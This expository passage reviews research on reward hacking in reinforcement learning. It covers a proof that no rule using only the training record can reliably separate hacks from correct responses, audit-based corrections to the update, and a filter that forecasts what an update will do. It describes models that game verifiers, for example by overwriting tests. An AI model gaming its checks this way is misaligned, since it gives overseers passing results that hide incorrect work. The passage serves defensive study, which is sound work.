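Could a cleverer rule separate hacks from correct responses using only the data that training already produces? Moya and colleagues proved that no such rule can guarantee success. They allow it to use every prompt, response, verifier label, policy probability and gradient from the whole run. The goal is to make hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. The proof works by swapping the labels:

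1. Take any division of the passing responses into correct ones and hacks. Then imagine a second world where the two groups trade places, so every hack is correct and every correct response is a hack.
2. The verifier accepts both groups in both worlds. Training therefore produces the same samples, scores and gradients in each.
3. A rule that sees only this record must make the same update in both worlds.
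4. If the update makes hacks less likely in one world, it makes correct responses less likely in the other. No update can succeed in both.

A monitor also cannot determine from the record whether any hacks exist, because the record would look the same if every passing response were correct. Even if the monitor is told that hacks exist, it will mislabel a given passing response at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

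The proof still applies to a fixed reference policy if the policy's probabilities are the same in both worlds. Moya and colleagues show this for the KL penalty, and the same argument covers quantilizers, ratio caps and probability floors. The KL penalty does limit the change in the total probability of hacks to √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.02 nats, that probability is within 10 percentage points of the reference's. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, and most of the useful policies in the coding example are near or above 2 nats.

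The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every division of responses into correct ones and hacks. A likelihood filter can still work well on a particular task if probability under the reference is connected to correctness. The swap then fails, because the reference would have been different if the correct responses and hacks had traded places. For example, if overwriting the tests were a legitimate technique, trusted programmers would use it, and a model trained on their work would give it a higher probability. Similarly, the probabilities of a model instructed to avoid exploits reflect information it has learned about what counts as an exploit.

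The usual reference, a model from an earlier training stage, has some of this connection because people write more honest programs than hacks. But *Countdown-Code* shows how easily the connection can weaken. Its fine-tuning data had passed through the same flawed tests that reinforcement learning later used, so the reference learned some of the errors it was supposed to help exclude. Developers cannot tell from the training record whether their reference has this problem, so they need some responses whose correctness they have checked another way.

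### Correcting the update with audits

An audit is a check that reveals whether a passing response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the update itself:

1. Audit some of the responses that pass the verifier.
2. From the hacks found, estimate the direction in parameter space that would make hacks more likely.
3. Remove the part of this direction that lies along the reward gradient.
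4. Subtract a multiple λ of the remainder from the usual update.

Removing the shared part keeps the correction from slowing the rise in the pass rate. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of correct responses and hacks, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses.

In a two-parameter example, let the reward gradient be (1, 0) and the gradient of the hack probability be (0.6, 0.8). An update along the reward gradient raises the pass rate at a rate of 1, and 0.6 of this comes from hacks. The part of the hack gradient perpendicular to the reward gradient is (0, 0.8), and subtracting it with λ = 1 gives the corrected update (1, −0.8). The pass rate still rises at a rate of 1, but the hack probability now falls at a rate of 0.04 and the probability of correct responses rises at a rate of 1.04. Hacks decline only if λ is above about 0.94.

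In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when audits covered every passing response, and to 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them. In a separate simulation, subtracting the full hack gradient without the projection initially made correct responses less likely as well.

These results are impressive, but the experiment was an easy case for auditing because the audits were free and always right, and the task had one simple hack. The formal guarantee assumes idealized continuous training and audits that cover every hack the policy produces. If only some hacks are audited, the estimate of the hack gradient is still correct on average as long as each audited hack is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited. For example, a hack with a 25% chance counts four times. Very small chances lead to large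 weights and noisy updates.

A likelihood filter could help developers choose which trajectories to audit, if they also audit some of the ones it keeps. In the earlier example, where the filter flagged 290 of 10,000 trajectories as improbable, developers could audit all 290 and a random 5% of the remaining 9,710, or about 775 trajectories. If 1,000 of the unflagged trajectories were common shortcuts, developers would find about 50 of them, and each would count 20 times to make up for the 5% sampling rate. If they audited only the flagged trajectories, they would find none of these shortcuts.

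### Forecasting what an update will do

Another way to filter is to predict how training on an example would change the agent's behavior. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this for small agents in simulated environments. Each new piece of experience consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. The method handles it as follows:

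1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one for a fixed number of steps on the existing data, and the other for the same number of steps with the new experience added.
2. Simulate what each copy would do.
3. Score both with the agent's current estimate of how much reward each course of action deserves.
4. Keep the new experience only if adding it does not lower the score.

To save time, the method runs this test only when the observed reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted. Unlike a likelihood filter, which flags surprising actions, this method flags surprising rewards and then checks what they would lead to.

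In one environment, the agent's job is to push a box upward, but a flawed cell gives 5 extra points whenever the agent steps on it. Collecting these points repeatedly moves the box down. The method rejected the experiences that led to this behavior. In a variant where the agent could collect the points and still push the box up, the method accepted all the experiences. Both versions had the bonus, so the difference came from whether collecting it interfered with pushing the box up.

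Across four grid environments and three simulated robots, agents with this filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while agents without it learned to hack the reward. On the robot tasks, the filtered agents also did much better than a policy frozen after its initial training, so the filter did not stop them from learning.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that each score is within ε of the true value, so the comparison between the two copies can be wrong by at most 2ε. The method therefore rejects anything that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects anything that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could still accumulate over many decisions.

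Accurate scores require some initial experience without hacks. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the flaw. For the grid environments, Opryshko and colleagues had to build versions without the flaw. In most experiments, they also used the environment's true rules to simulate what each copy would do. In one experiment, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, so they had to supply a separate model without this illusion.

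None of the experiments used language models. Two short training runs for every suspicious trajectory would take far more compute than calculating its probability under a reference policy, though developers could reduce the compute by testing trajectories in groups. They would also need a way to score the resulting models that does not share the verifier's flaws.
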